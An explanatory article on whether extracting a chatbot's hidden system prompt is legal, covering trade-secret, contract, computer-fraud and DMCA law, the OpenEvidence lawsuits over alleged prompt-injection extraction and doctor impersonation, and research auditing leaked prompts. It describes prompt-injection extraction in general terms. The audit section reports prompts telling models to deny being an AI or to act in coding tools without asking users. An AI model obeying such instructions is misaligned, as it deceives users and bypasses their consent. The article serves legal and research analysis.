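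Article 3 of the EU's trade-secrets directive similarly permits observing, studying, disassembling or testing a publicly available product. If the product is not public, the person studying it must have it lawfully and have no valid duty to limit what they learn. Brightwell's shopping assistant is open to everyone, so a competitor could probably test it freely. Carrow sells only to hospitals, so a clause in a hospital's contract could make the same tests unlawful. The directive's preamble makes this distinction less clear because it generally allows contracts to prohibit reverse engineering, subject to any limits set by law.

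These rules clearly protect a competitor who puts 500 pharmacy questions to Carrow's assistant and infers from the answers how it weighs clinical trials. They are less clear about one who gets the assistant to recite its instructions, because that competitor would have the document itself. Kenedy and Rutledge, two lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke writing for Law Bulletin Media (2025), note that people may take a machine apart to learn how it works but may not break in and steal the blueprints, and they find it unclear which comparison fits extraction better. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, was less hesitant in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), calling extraction "a widely practiced form of AI reverse engineering."

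The company's software places the prompt in the same document as the user's message and has the model answer from both. This favors Grimmelmann's view and weakens the comparison with stolen blueprints, which assumes that the company kept the prompt somewhere users could not access.

The best reason to treat extraction differently is that it can take little time or money. Reverse engineering usually takes enough of both to give the first company a head start in recovering its investment. If a competitor could get Carrow's 14 pages in an afternoon, Carrow would have no head start. However, Florida made much the same argument for a statute that banned molding directly from a finished boat hull but left slower copying methods legal, and the Supreme Court struck the statute down. The case concerned the limits that patent law places on states, so it does not settle how to read the 2016 Act, but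 it is a poor precedent for arguing that copying becomes unlawful when it is easy.

### Lawful conduct can still be improper

A method of getting a secret can be improper even if it breaks no other law. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that two photographers could be liable for taking aerial pictures of a half-built DuPont chemical plant in Texas for a client they would not name. DuPont said that the layout of the plant revealed a secret process. The flight was legal, but the court found it unreasonable to expect DuPont to put a roof over a construction site.

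Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bloomberg Law that the same pictures are now free on Google Earth. He used the case to show that "improper" depends on context, including how hard a secret is to protect at the time. He expects an "arms race" over AI as well, and thinks that "at some point, a court will say the model-maker did enough" even if a clever user can still get past its defenses. On that view, extracting a prompt may be more likely to count as improper if the assistant was carefully protected.

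In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), Aqua Connect alleged that a competitor had reverse engineered its software in breach of a license that forbade this. A federal court in California held that the breach did not make reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Aqua Connect therefore could not base a trade-secret claim on the breach, though it might have had a contract claim.

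Compulife, which sells a database of life insurance premiums, also ran a public website where anyone could get a free quote. Competitors hired a hacker, whose software requested more than 43 million quotes and so copied a large part of the database. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, disagreed with the trial judge and held that collecting public quotes could be misappropriation. It reasoned that Compulife had let the public look up as many quotes as people practically could, but a robot can take far more. Compulife won the retrial, and the appeals court upheld that result in 2024.

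The two decisions are compatible. Under *Aqua Connect*, a ban in the terms of use does not by itself make a method improper. Under *Compulife*, a method can be improper even when the information is publicly accessible, and scale matters. A competitor whose software sent Carrow's assistant 100,000 questions to find its 1,000-patient threshold could therefore face more legal risk than one who got the whole prompt in a single conversation, even though the mass questioning is much closer to ordinary reverse engineering.

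But *Compulife* is an imperfect precedent for prompts. Each insurance quote was public and only the whole collection was secret, whereas Carrow never showed its users any part of the prompt. A court could find extraction worse than what Compulife's competitors did for that reason, or it could share Hrdy's doubt that a company has reasonably protected text that its assistant gives to anyone who asks.

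Misrepresentation is easier to judge because the Act lists it as an improper means, and registering under a false identity is misrepresentation. Fabio Marino, a trade-secrets lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that a user with legitimate access who asked the right questions could argue that there was no misappropriation. Agatha Liu of the law firm Duane Morris said that hacking an AI to reveal its prompts was "not a good thing, but it's not terribly illegal." The use of a false identity therefore mattered as much in OpenEvidence's lawsuits as anything its competitors typed.

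### OpenEvidence against Pathway

OpenEvidence filed its first suit in the federal court in Massachusetts on February 26, 2025. Its complaint accused Pathway Medical and Louis Mullie, Pathway's chief medical officer, of "brazen efforts, over a period of many months" to compromise its platform. Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence alleged dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model disregard its instructions. OpenEvidence also alleged that Pathway had impersonated a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to get around OpenEvidence's restrictions on use by people outside medicine.

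The company claimed misappropriation of trade secrets, computer fraud, breach of contract, bypassing of a copyright lock, and unfair competition. It asked for access to Pathway's source code and internal communications, and for the destruction of Pathway's products.

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed that June, described a much smaller incident, a single 15-minute chat in November 2024. Mullie, a licensed doctor in Canada, had opened the account with his real name and email address. OpenEvidence asks American health workers for their National Provider Identifier, a government-issued number that Canadian doctors do not have. Pathway did not deny that the number on Mullie's account was invalid.

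Pathway said in a footnote that OpenEvidence's complaint left out the chatbot's replies, and that all of them were refusals to answer because the question was outside the product's scope. Pathway did not ask the judge to rely on this, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss must generally accept the plaintiff's factual allegations. No court checked either side's account. If Pathway's account is right, the best-known lawsuit over prompt extraction concerned an attempt that OpenEvidence's safeguards blocked.

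Pathway's main legal argument followed from this. The Act defines misappropriation as acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, so a failed attempt does not qualify. OpenEvidence had alleged actual acquisition only "on information and belief." The argument is strong against a demand for damages, since a company that kept its secret has lost little. It is weaker against a request for an injunction, because the Act also lets judges forbid *threatened* misappropriation, which OpenEvidence had also alleged.

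Pathway also argued that OpenEvidence had described its secret only in metaphors, such as "brain," "blueprint" and "crown jewel," and had not shown the court the prompt even under seal. It accused OpenEvidence of the same conduct, alleging that the company's technical lead of engineering, who is not a doctor, had opened a Pathway account by posing as a credentialed physician. Pathway called such accounts a shared industry practice for evaluating competitors. A shared practice would not make misrepresentation lawful, but a company would have trouble persuading a jury that a rival acted improperly by doing what its own staff did.

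The dispute over the false identifier depends on what it gave Mullie. OpenEvidence offered unlimited free access to health professionals and limited free access to everyone else. Pathway argued that Mullie could have had the same conversation without an account. If so, the false number would have let him ask more questions but given him no better chance of seeing the prompt. Even if the chatbot had revealed it, it is doubtful that he would have acquired it by misrepresentation. OpenEvidence's position would have been much stronger if the account had opened features that the public version lacked.

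### The suits against Doximity and Veracity

On June 20, 2025, OpenEvidence sued Doximity, a publicly traded company that provides digital services to doctors, and Doximity's chief technology officer and director of AI. According to Legal.io's *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI Trade Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity's engineers posed as doctors, one of them as a gastroenterologist, and used what they learned to speed up their own AI products. Doximity denied the allegations.

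Stephen Broome, OpenEvidence's lead lawyer in that case, conceded that the technical facts might be new but said that trade-secret and computer-fraud law clearly protect underlying code. Even if a prompt counts as code, OpenEvidence also had to show that the method used to extract it was improper, because reverse engineering a program does not by itself misappropriate its secrets. Broome tried to show this by describing prompt injection as one of the "most dangerous forms of cyberattack" on AI systems.

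OpenEvidence filed a third suit that June, against Veracity Health, in the federal district court that covers San Francisco. It accused Veracity of violating OpenEvidence's terms of service to access its product and obtain information from it.

In August 2025, Doximity announced that it was buying Pathway. OpenEvidence withdrew its suit against Pathway on October 23, before the court ruled on the motion to dismiss. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity because it considered this more efficient. A week later, OpenEvidence's lawyers told the California court that the company had settled with Veracity. The terms were not available when Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) was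 published.

Only the Doximity case remained, and it had become a broader fight between competitors. In September, Doximity asked the court to dismiss the suit, accusing OpenEvidence of trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition," according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). By late November, two of OpenEvidence's rivals were accusing it of a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation." Doximity filed counterclaims for defamation, false advertising and unfair business practices.

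OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secret claim, which would have tested whether extraction is reverse engineering. It continued to press claims of computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense), according to *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report based on coverage in Fierce Healthcare. OpenEvidence's reasons for dropping the trade-secret claim are not public. One advantage of the remaining claims is that a company can bring them without telling the court exactly what its secret is or proving that it has one.

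In January 2026, Judge Richard Stearns allowed both sides' claims and counterclaims to go forward, according to 何. Such a ruling normally decides only whether the alleged conduct would be unlawful if it occurred. It was still a modest success for OpenEvidence because it showed that a company could get this kind of lawsuit past the first stage without claiming a trade secret.

OpenEvidence and Doximity reached an agreement in principle on October 15, 2026, and asked the court the next day to dismiss the entire case permanently. They were exchanging evidence at the time, and OpenEvidence faced a deadline to hand over important communications after a dispute over the history of its messaging app. The conflict had grown to include allegations of corporate espionage, doctor impersonation and harassment (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

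The litigation lasted some 20 months and left nearly every legal question about extraction open. No court decided whether any competitor obtained OpenEvidence's prompt, whether prompt injection is an improper means, or whether using a false identifier makes it one. After the Pathway suit ended, Gershenson and Pope (2026) wrote in *Will AI Upend IP?* that it had raised the key issues but left them unanswered for now. The Doximity settlement did not resolve them either, and no court appears to have ruled on them in any other case.

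### Breach of contract

A contract claim is the simplest alternative to a trade-secret claim. A company can ban extraction in its terms of use, and it then has to prove only that the user agreed to the terms, broke them and caused harm. Sarah Tishler, a partner at the law firm Beck Reed Riden, thinks the Doximity case should make companies consider how much their terms of service matter in protecting intellectual property.

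It is often doubtful that the user agreed to the terms. Under OpenEvidence's terms, anyone who used the service accepted them, registered or not. Pathway replied that unregistered visitors never saw a request to agree, and that Massachusetts courts do not enforce "browsewrap" terms, which a site posts without requiring users to accept them. This argument is convincing for a casual visitor but less so for Mullie, who registered an account, and it would fail if the registration page had made him tick a box to accept the terms. A company can avoid the problem by requiring users to register and click to accept its terms.

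Harm is harder to prove. Pathway argued that its conversation, which "went nowhere," had not harmed OpenEvidence, and said OpenEvidence had ignored its request to explain the damage. Even a successful extraction may cause little measurable loss. Grimmelmann told Bloomberg Law that OpenEvidence's account of the damage seemed exaggerated, because a system prompt is "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model." Carrow could at least cite its test results. Brightwell would have to argue that it lost sales because shoppers found out about the line on trade-ins, which it might not want to do in public.

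A contract also would not help Carrow against a competitor who found the prompt online after a pharmacist had extracted and posted it. Carrow could have a trade-secret claim against that competitor, but only if the competitor had reason to know that someone had obtained the text improperly.

A person's reason for extracting a prompt does not affect whether they broke a contract. A consumer group that extracted Brightwell's prompt to find out whether the shop was steering its customers would break the same clause as a rival shop. The group would have a good argument that it had caused no loss the law should compensate, but it might have to pay a lawyer to make that argument.

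### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding their authorized access. Courts tend to read the Act narrowly because a violation can be a crime as well as grounds for a lawsuit.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to search a license-plate database, which his department's rules forbade. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his purpose. Under this reading, a user exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of a computer that are closed to them. The following year, in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit concluded that the Act probably does not cover web pages that anyone can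 open without a password.

Pathway relied on both cases. It argued that OpenEvidence's website was open to the public without a login, so there was no closed gate for Mullie to get through. OpenEvidence could answer that public access to the chat window did not extend to the system prompt. On that view, a user who gets the prompt has obtained information from a part of the computer that is off limits to him, as if he had opened a locked folder on a system he was allowed to use.

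The comparison with a locked folder is weak for most chatbots, because the model uses the prompt and the user's message together to produce its answer. A judge could treat a reliable refusal to reveal the prompt as an access barrier. But the company would then have to explain why its own software sometimes revealed the prompt to a user who had only typed messages.

The dispute over the identifier also affects this claim. Using a false credential to unlock a restricted account looks much more like ordinary unauthorized access than conversing with a chatbot does. In Pathway's case, though, the restriction limited how many questions a visitor could ask.

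Pathway also argued that OpenEvidence had no qualifying loss. A company that sues under the Act typically has to show at least $5,000 of loss, and OpenEvidence counted the cost of blocking accounts linked to Pathway. Pathway replied that the Act covers technological harm, such as corrupted files or a crashed service, and quoted *Van Buren* in support. But the Act's definition of loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense, so money spent on finding and shutting out an intruder might count. Pathway's stronger argument was probably that the costs must result from an actual violation.

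Its claim to have obtained no information may also be hasty. The Act doesn't require "information" to be secret or valuable, so a refusal arguably counts. But a court that accepted this literal reading would turn any forbidden question into a potential federal offense, whether or not the chatbot answered. According to Grimmelmann, people treat getting a new model's system prompt as "a competitive sport." Courts that already worry about making criminals of people who ignore a website's terms would probably hesitate to criminalize these people too.

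Sending a warning may give a company a better claim. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which Pathway cited, the Ninth Circuit held that violating a website's terms does not by itself break the Act, but it found Power liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. If Carrow discovered an extraction attempt, it could close the competitor's account and send a similar letter. Any later visit under another name would be much riskier for the competitor than the first.

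OpenEvidence's computer-fraud claim against Doximity survived Doximity's objections in January 2026. But OpenEvidence had alleged impersonation as well as prompt injection, so the ruling does not show that prompt injection alone would be enough to support such a claim.

### The ban on bypassing copyright locks

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, typically encryption or a password. OpenEvidence argued that its competitors had tried to get around such a measure, which was probably its weakest claim.

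A circumvention claim requires the prompt to be a copyrighted work, and it is uncertain whether a list of instructions qualifies. Pathway also argued that the circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement, citing a 2004 decision of the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that mainly hears patent cases. Other courts disagree, including the Ninth Circuit, which rejected that requirement in 2010, so the answer could depend on where a company sues.

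A company must also have a measure that controls access to the prompt. According to Barry Sookman (2025), the statute requires that the measure, in its ordinary operation, make the user apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. A password meets this test because an authorized person can enter it and read the work. A model's tendency to refuse works differently. Carrow's own engineers read the prompt by opening a file, and no access code would make the assistant release it to an authorized customer.

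The test comes from Barry Sookman's account of a ruling in a dispute between OpenAI and Ziff Davis, a publisher that accused OpenAI of copyright infringement. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away from parts of a site. On December 15, 2025, Judge Stein (2025) dismissed two of Ziff Davis's claims and part of a third in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Sookman reports that the judge did not regard robots.txt as an access control and found no circumvention either way.

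A line in a system prompt that tells the model to keep the prompt confidential resembles robots.txt, because it is a written request rather than a barrier. It is more effective in practice, since it relies on the company's own model, which may refuse to reveal the prompt, rather than on the visitor's cooperation, but it still does not require a key for access. OpenAI keeps its own prompts private, but it won a ruling that would make it harder to use the DMCA against someone who extracted them.

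Pathway had two other precedents. Courts in Massachusetts have held that logging in with a valid username and password, even without permission, is not circumvention. This helped Pathway less than the company suggested, because the identifier on Mullie's account was not valid. In a 2004 dispute over printer cartridges, another appeals court held that the DMCA does not naturally cover a lock on one entrance when another is open. If anyone could use OpenEvidence's chatbot without registering, the same reasoning applied to the identifier.

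The U.S. Copyright Office has come closest to an official view on chatbots. Every three years it considers requests for exemptions from the DMCA's ban on circumvention, and in 2024 researchers asked to be allowed to get around AI models' safeguards to study them. Pathway quoted the Office's recommendation as saying that the ban "does not inhibit the research" to the extent that the research relies on "adversarial prompting," meaning inputs intended to get past those safeguards. According to Pathway, the Office reasoned that such inputs are technically indistinguishable from ordinary ones, so typing them does not circumvent anything.

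The Office's view does not bind courts, and it concerned research on safeguards, not copying by a competitor. But whether an input circumvents a lock should not depend on who types it, so the same reasoning would protect a competitor. For researchers who want to audit a chatbot's hidden instructions, the finding removes the threat of a DMCA claim, but the company's terms of use can still forbid the work.

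## What prompt extraction does to enforceable confidentiality

A company that could otherwise win a lawsuit over prompt extraction still needs a secret to protect, and hidden prompts often leak. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) studied 407 prompts from 62 companies, all taken from public collections. Some were officially published, while others were leaked or reconstructed and could not be verified. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported recovering all or nearly all of the system prompt from each of 41 commercial models, judging success by whether repeated attempts gave consistent results.

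Security specialists already plan for system prompts to leak. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025), OWASP, a nonprofit that advises software developers, tells companies not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control. It advises them to keep passwords and database details out of the prompt and to have ordinary software check what each user may do. Suppose a bank's prompt tells its assistant that customers may transfer at most $5,000 a day. A customer who persuades the model to ignore the rule can exceed the limit unless the bank's payment system also enforces it. With that check in place, learning the limit from a leaked prompt doesn't help the customer exceed it.

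OWASP warns that training a model to keep its prompt private does not guarantee that it will, and recommends checking each answer with a separate program. It adds that people can work out many of a prompt's rules just by using the product. This is security advice, so it does not settle whether a prompt has commercial value. Carrow, the fictional maker of the pharmacists' assistant, could follow all of it and still lose the benefit of months of work if its ranking rules leaked.

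### The odds of staying hidden

A very small risk per user becomes a large one when a product has millions of users. If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the prompt to the public, the chance that it stays hidden is about 37 percent after a million users (0.999999 to the power of one million) and about 0.7 percent after five million. To have a 99 percent chance of keeping it hidden with five million users, the company would have to cut each user's chance of exposing it to about one in 500 million.

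The one-in-a-million rate is invented, and nobody appears to have published a measured one. The calculation also assumes that the prompt never changes, that every user has the same chance of extracting it, and that users succeed independently. A few determined users with a much higher chance make exposure more likely than calculated, even if the average chance is the same. Exposures may also cluster, because one fault in a product can reveal the prompt to many people on the same day. For a given average risk, clustering makes the prompt more likely to stay hidden.

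The number of users matters most. At the same rate, if 2,000 pharmacists use Carrow's assistant, its prompt has a 99.8 percent chance of staying hidden.

### Whether an obtainable prompt is "readily ascertainable"

A system prompt that will almost certainly leak someday may still be very hard for a particular competitor to get. If each extraction attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a rival who tries once will almost certainly fail, so the prompt is not readily ascertainable in any ordinary sense. This reasoning does not apply if the assistant recites its instructions to most people who ask.

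Even an easily extracted prompt might keep its protection if a court held that extraction was an improper means. Gershenson and Pope think a court would be more likely to hold this if the user broke the product's terms of use.

A company that sues over extraction has to show that the rival obtained the text, but the easier it makes this sound, the weaker its claim to a secret becomes. According to Bush and Gray's *Prompt Injection Hacking*, Doximity told the court that OpenEvidence's own allegations showed that "any member of the public could easily" get the same information by asking.

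State laws differ on whether a competitor who got information improperly can defend itself by showing that the information was readily ascertainable. Graves (2025), in *What Is Ready Ascertainability?*, reports that Nevada's highest court allowed this defense in 2018, holding that such a defendant may still show that other people could readily find the information. A Texas court had rejected it in 2012, before the state adopted its current statute, and considered how the defendant got the information rather than how he could have. California left the phrase "readily ascertainable" out of its definition of a trade secret.

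Suppose a rival bribed a Carrow employee for a prompt that the assistant would have recited to any pharmacist who asked. Under the Nevada rule, Carrow might have no trade-secret claim because the prompt was not secret. Under the older Texas approach, the bribe would decide the case in Carrow's favor.

Graves would reserve "readily ascertainable" for information that someone can easily assemble from several public sources, and would treat reverse engineering separately. By that definition, a prompt posted on several websites would probably be readily ascertainable, but one that nobody has posted rarely would be, even if the chatbot sometimes leaks it.

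### Whether measures that fail can be reasonable

Trade secret law does not require perfect security. Most states have adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law. According to its official comments, which WIPO reproduces, courts do not require "extreme and unduly expensive" precautions against flagrant industrial espionage.

A precaution is harder to defend if the company knew it would fail. Gershenson and Pope note that measures good enough to stop a stagecoach robbery would not be reasonable against digital piracy. They expect courts to require more than passwords and confidentiality agreements from companies with public chatbots. A company might have to test its defenses, keep logs, limit who gets an account, and record what it did after each leak.

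Many companies may fall short of this. Patsakis and colleagues examined a sample of prompts covering all 62 companies and found protective instructions in the prompts of 35. Most of those only told the model not to disclose its instructions. The researchers could see the prompts but not any filters outside them, so some of these companies may have had stronger protection. A company with no other protection would have a weak case, because standard industry guidance warns against relying on the model for it.

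A defendant could also quote OWASP's advice that a prompt is not a secret. Carrow could answer that it had adopted the separate output check OWASP recommends and had closed accounts when it detected extraction attempts. Troutman Pepper Locke expected OpenEvidence to argue similarly that it was watching for prompt injection and acted quickly. This argument would weaken if strangers posted the prompt several times and the company changed nothing.

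Courts could respond by raising the standard for trade secret protection instead of abandoning it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* quotes a prediction that AI will have the same effect as the internet did in the 1990s, when commentators feared the end of trade secrets but companies ended up needing better safeguards. Gershenson and Pope see a drawback, since money spent on a defensive arms race can't be spent on improving the product.

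### When a stranger posts the text

A dispute over DVDs is the best guide to what happens after a leak. Film companies scrambled the films on their discs, and the DVD Copy Control Association licensed the unscrambling technology to manufacturers that promised to keep it confidential. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS that could unscramble the discs appeared online. The association believed that the program's author had reverse engineered a licensee's software in breach of the license. Andrew Bunner posted the program because he thought other users of the Linux operating system would find it useful.

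The association's side sent 66 demands for removal in November, and about 25 sites came down. When the association sued on December 27, it counted at least 118 web pages, in 11 states and 11 countries, that displayed the program or linked to it. The lawsuit angered programmers, some of whom handed out disks at the courthouse and printed parts of the code on T-shirts. The trial judge ordered Bunner and others to stop posting the program. He reasoned that if posting a trade secret ended its protection, people who stole one would be encouraged to post it as quickly and widely as possible.

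In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that an order against disclosure did not violate free speech, assuming that trade-secret law justified it, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether it did. The California Court of Appeal concluded in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004) that it did not. The association had no evidence that the technology was still secret when Bunner posted it, and by the time it sued, anyone interested could download the program, so there was no longer a secret for an order to protect.

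According to the court, a trade secret may survive a posting that is obscure, brief or otherwise limited, because the information may remain unknown to potential competitors, the people whose knowledge matters. A federal judge in Virginia had gone further in 1995, in a case over Church of Scientology documents. FindLaw's *Confidential Trade Secret* quotes her as writing that a trade secret posted on the internet is "effectively part of the public domain."

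*Saving Trade Secret Disclosures on the Internet through Sequential Preservation* (Rowe, 2007) proposes a way to save some secrets from that outcome. Courts would consider how quickly the owner acted, how far the information spread, and whether the recipient had reason to know it was a trade secret. If a pharmacist posted Carrow's prompt on a small forum and Carrow had it removed six hours later, after 40 people had seen it, Carrow would have a good chance of keeping its secret. The maker of a famous chatbot would have a much smaller chance because, as with DeCSS, eager readers would copy the text immediately.

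System prompts complicate the DVD precedent in two ways. First, DeCSS plainly worked, whereas a posted prompt may be incomplete or partly invented, so a competitor cannot be sure what it has learned. A lawsuit or removal demand could resolve that doubt by confirming that the text is genuine. Second, prompts change. Patsakis and colleagues found that successive versions of some prompts differed by thousands of words. Carrow's July text might therefore reveal little about rules added in September, and those rules could still be a trade secret even if the July text no longer was.

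### Who is still bound

Carrow's confidentiality rights are strongest against its employees. They have signed confidentiality agreements, and disclosing the prompt would be misappropriation. Publication would not erase that liability. The California Court of Appeal cited a 1966 decision under which an owner could still seek damages from the original wrongdoer after the secret became public.

A hospital is bound by its agreement for as long as the agreement lasts. Gershenson and Pope cite a 2024 appeals-court decision, *Analog Technologies v. Analog Devices*, in which a trade-secret claim failed because the contract no longer restricted how the other company used the information. Carrow should therefore make sure a hospital's duty of secrecy continues after the hospital stops using the assistant.

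Registered users are harder to hold to secrecy, because it is doubtful that standard terms of use create a duty of confidentiality. They could have a duty even without a contract, though. Under the federal Act, someone who learns a secret by accident can be liable for disclosing or using it if, before materially changing their position, they knew or had reason to know that it was a secret and that they had learned it by accident. If Carrow's assistant printed its ranking rules by mistake while answering an ordinary question about drug interactions, a pharmacist who recognized what they were and sold them to a rival could be liable. But the official comments on the Uniform Act, which has a similar rule, exclude accidents caused by the owner's failure to take reasonable care.

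A rival that gets the prompt from someone it knows stole it is also liable, provided the prompt is still secret. Once the text is widely available, the default rule, as Rowe describes it, lets even competitors use it. But if a rival took the prompt before publication, the Uniform Act allows a court to extend an order against that rival for long enough to remove its head start.

An anonymous poster may be liable in principle but impossible to find, and a poster with no money cannot pay damages. The California Court of Appeal shared another judge's concern that such posters could permanently destroy a valuable secret and leave nobody to hold responsible.

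People are generally free to read the text after it has been extracted. EFF's *Misappropriation Of Trade Secrets* summarizes a 1995 federal decision that merely downloading information from the internet is not misappropriation. In Bunner's case, the association argued that anyone who knew of the program's improper origin could be liable for reposting it. The court replied that, after enough publicity, this rule would make the general public liable for repeating what everyone already knew.

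### Whether leaky secrecy deserves legal support

Secrecy of this kind can mainly bind people who obey the law. A university that wants to audit Brightwell's shopping assistant will probably ask its lawyers to read the terms of use, and may then give up. An enthusiast who ignores the terms can extract the prompt and post it anonymously. The public then gets a text of uncertain accuracy, while the people best able to check it stay away. Rivals can read the posted copy too, so secrecy loses much of its commercial benefit but still hinders scrutiny.

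The usual argument for protecting prompts that can be extracted is that burglary is illegal even though locks are often broken. Bush and Gray think existing precedents favor treating prompt injection as misappropriation. They read *Compulife*, a decision about insurance quotes, as holding that a method of taking information is not proper merely because the owner protected the information inadequately. Otherwise the law would protect only companies with excellent defenses, which need legal protection least.

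The law is most useful against competitors, who have the most to gain from a stolen prompt. A rival company has a known address and money to pay damages, and in a lawsuit it has to hand over internal documents that may show where its product came from. The threat of a lawsuit could deter competitors even if nobody can stop anonymous users from posting prompts.

This is a good argument for letting Carrow sue a rival that bribes an employee or poses as a hospital to get its prompt, but it does little to justify using the same law to keep the public from learning what a chatbot has been told. An audit doesn't take customers from Carrow unless the auditor publishes the ranking rules. A court or legislature could protect the prompt against commercial copying and still allow good-faith research into it.

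Experience in computer security gives some reason to doubt that companies need as much secrecy as they say. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that companies in that field long argued that openness would discourage innovation, but the trend toward transparency continued, apparently without crippling the industry. The comparison is weaker for a deployer whose product is mostly its prompt.

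How much a company loses under a duty to publish therefore depends partly on how long its prompt would otherwise have stayed secret. The maker of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users probably cannot keep a prompt hidden for long, so publishing it would mostly replace an unreliable copy with an accurate one. Carrow has a few thousand users and negotiated contracts with their employers, so its prompt might stay secret for years. A duty to publish would take away a secret that the courts could still have protected.

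## What the public learns from a published prompt

A duty to publish helps the public only if people can learn something from the text. Anyone who read Brightwell's three-sentence prompt would know why its assistant keeps bringing up the trade-in offer. Most commercial prompts are much longer, and their effects are harder to guess. Researchers have recently studied what these prompts contain, what users want to know about them, and how well the text predicts a chatbot's behavior.

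### What users say they want

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, gathered 1,309 system prompts, sorted their contents into seven topics, and surveyed 109 English-speaking AI users. Participants read real examples from Anthropic and xAI, then answered questions about what companies should disclose and when. About 89 percent wanted at least some transparency. For 21 percent, it depended on the situation, and participants in this group mentioned legal, medical and financial advice.

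Many participants also accepted arguments for secrecy, with 73 percent agreeing that publication could create security risks and 57 percent that it could lead to misuse. As for the form of disclosure, 27 percent preferred the complete prompt and 23 percent a summary, while smaller groups wanted explanations or information on particular topics. The most popular times for disclosure were at first use, after a system update, and on request in the settings menu.

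Favoring transparency in a survey takes no effort, and Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated preferences instead of behavior. Nearly nine in ten participants already knew or suspected that system prompts existed, so they may have been better informed than most users. The survey is good evidence that people like them want the option to read system prompts, but it doesn't show how many would open a long one or what they would understand from it.

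### An audit of 88 products

In the survey, some participants feared that companies would slant a chatbot's answers in their own favor. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for instructions of that kind in the prompts of 88 commercial products, including 37 general chatbots and 25 coding assistants. They took the prompts from public collections of leaked and officially released prompts.

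The researchers judged each prompt passage by passage, usually one sentence at a time, on whether its instructions made the AI open about being an AI, truthful, careful with private data, safe when using tools, respectful of users' choices, firm with unsafe requests, protective of people at risk, and fair. They labeled each relevant passage protective or problematic and ignored instructions that a product needed to work. A Claude model proposed the labels, six trained reviewers checked them, and three experts made the final decisions. All three experts had to agree before a passage counted as problematic, because a mistaken accusation could damage a company's reputation.

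Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had one under each of the eight criteria. In 34 products, at least one instruction worked against users. For example, one prompt forbade the model to say that it was an AI, and another told it to include personal information in its answers without explaining where the information came from. Prompts for several coding tools told the model to carry out its plans without asking the user first. Some of this text became public only through leaks, so the audit is the best evidence that publication would reveal instructions users might object to.

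Readers will sometimes disagree about which instructions are objectionable. The experts set aside 29 passages as borderline, including one that told a chatbot never to suggest ending a conversation. Brightwell's rule against outside repairers would probably count as problematic, since the assistant would work without it. But the auditors might treat the trade-in line as part of a shop assistant's basic job and not count it.

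The audit's scores are less reliable than its examples. The average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 by the end of 2025, while the average number of protective instructions rose from 15 to 38. Lin and colleagues present that rise as progress, but protective instructions became less frequent per page. Anthropic scored highest, with 62 protective instructions per product. Anthropic's 80 percent cut to Claude Code's prompt would probably lower that score even if the product behaved just as well. A Claude model also did the first screening, and the people who checked its work started from its list.

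Leaked prompts may also be out of date, and products whose prompts leak easily may differ from the rest. The most important limit, though, is that the auditors read instructions and did not test products. Only about 60 percent of products had any protective instruction on unsafe requests, but the others may still refuse such requests because developers also train models to do so.

### How a harmless line can change the answers

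Anna Neumann, who led the user survey, also led an experiment on how the placement of information changes a model's answers. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) tested six 2024 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers told each model, either in the system prompt or in a user message, that its user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians or people with a chronic illness. The model then wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups.

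A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers took the difference between the most and least negative scores across the 50 kinds of user, then averaged these differences. A high average means the model describes the same people very differently depending on who is asking.

The average was higher in five of the six models when the fact was in the system prompt. It rose by 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.197 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.127 for GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo." When the user supplied the same fact, it neutrally described centrists as people who draw ideas from left and right.

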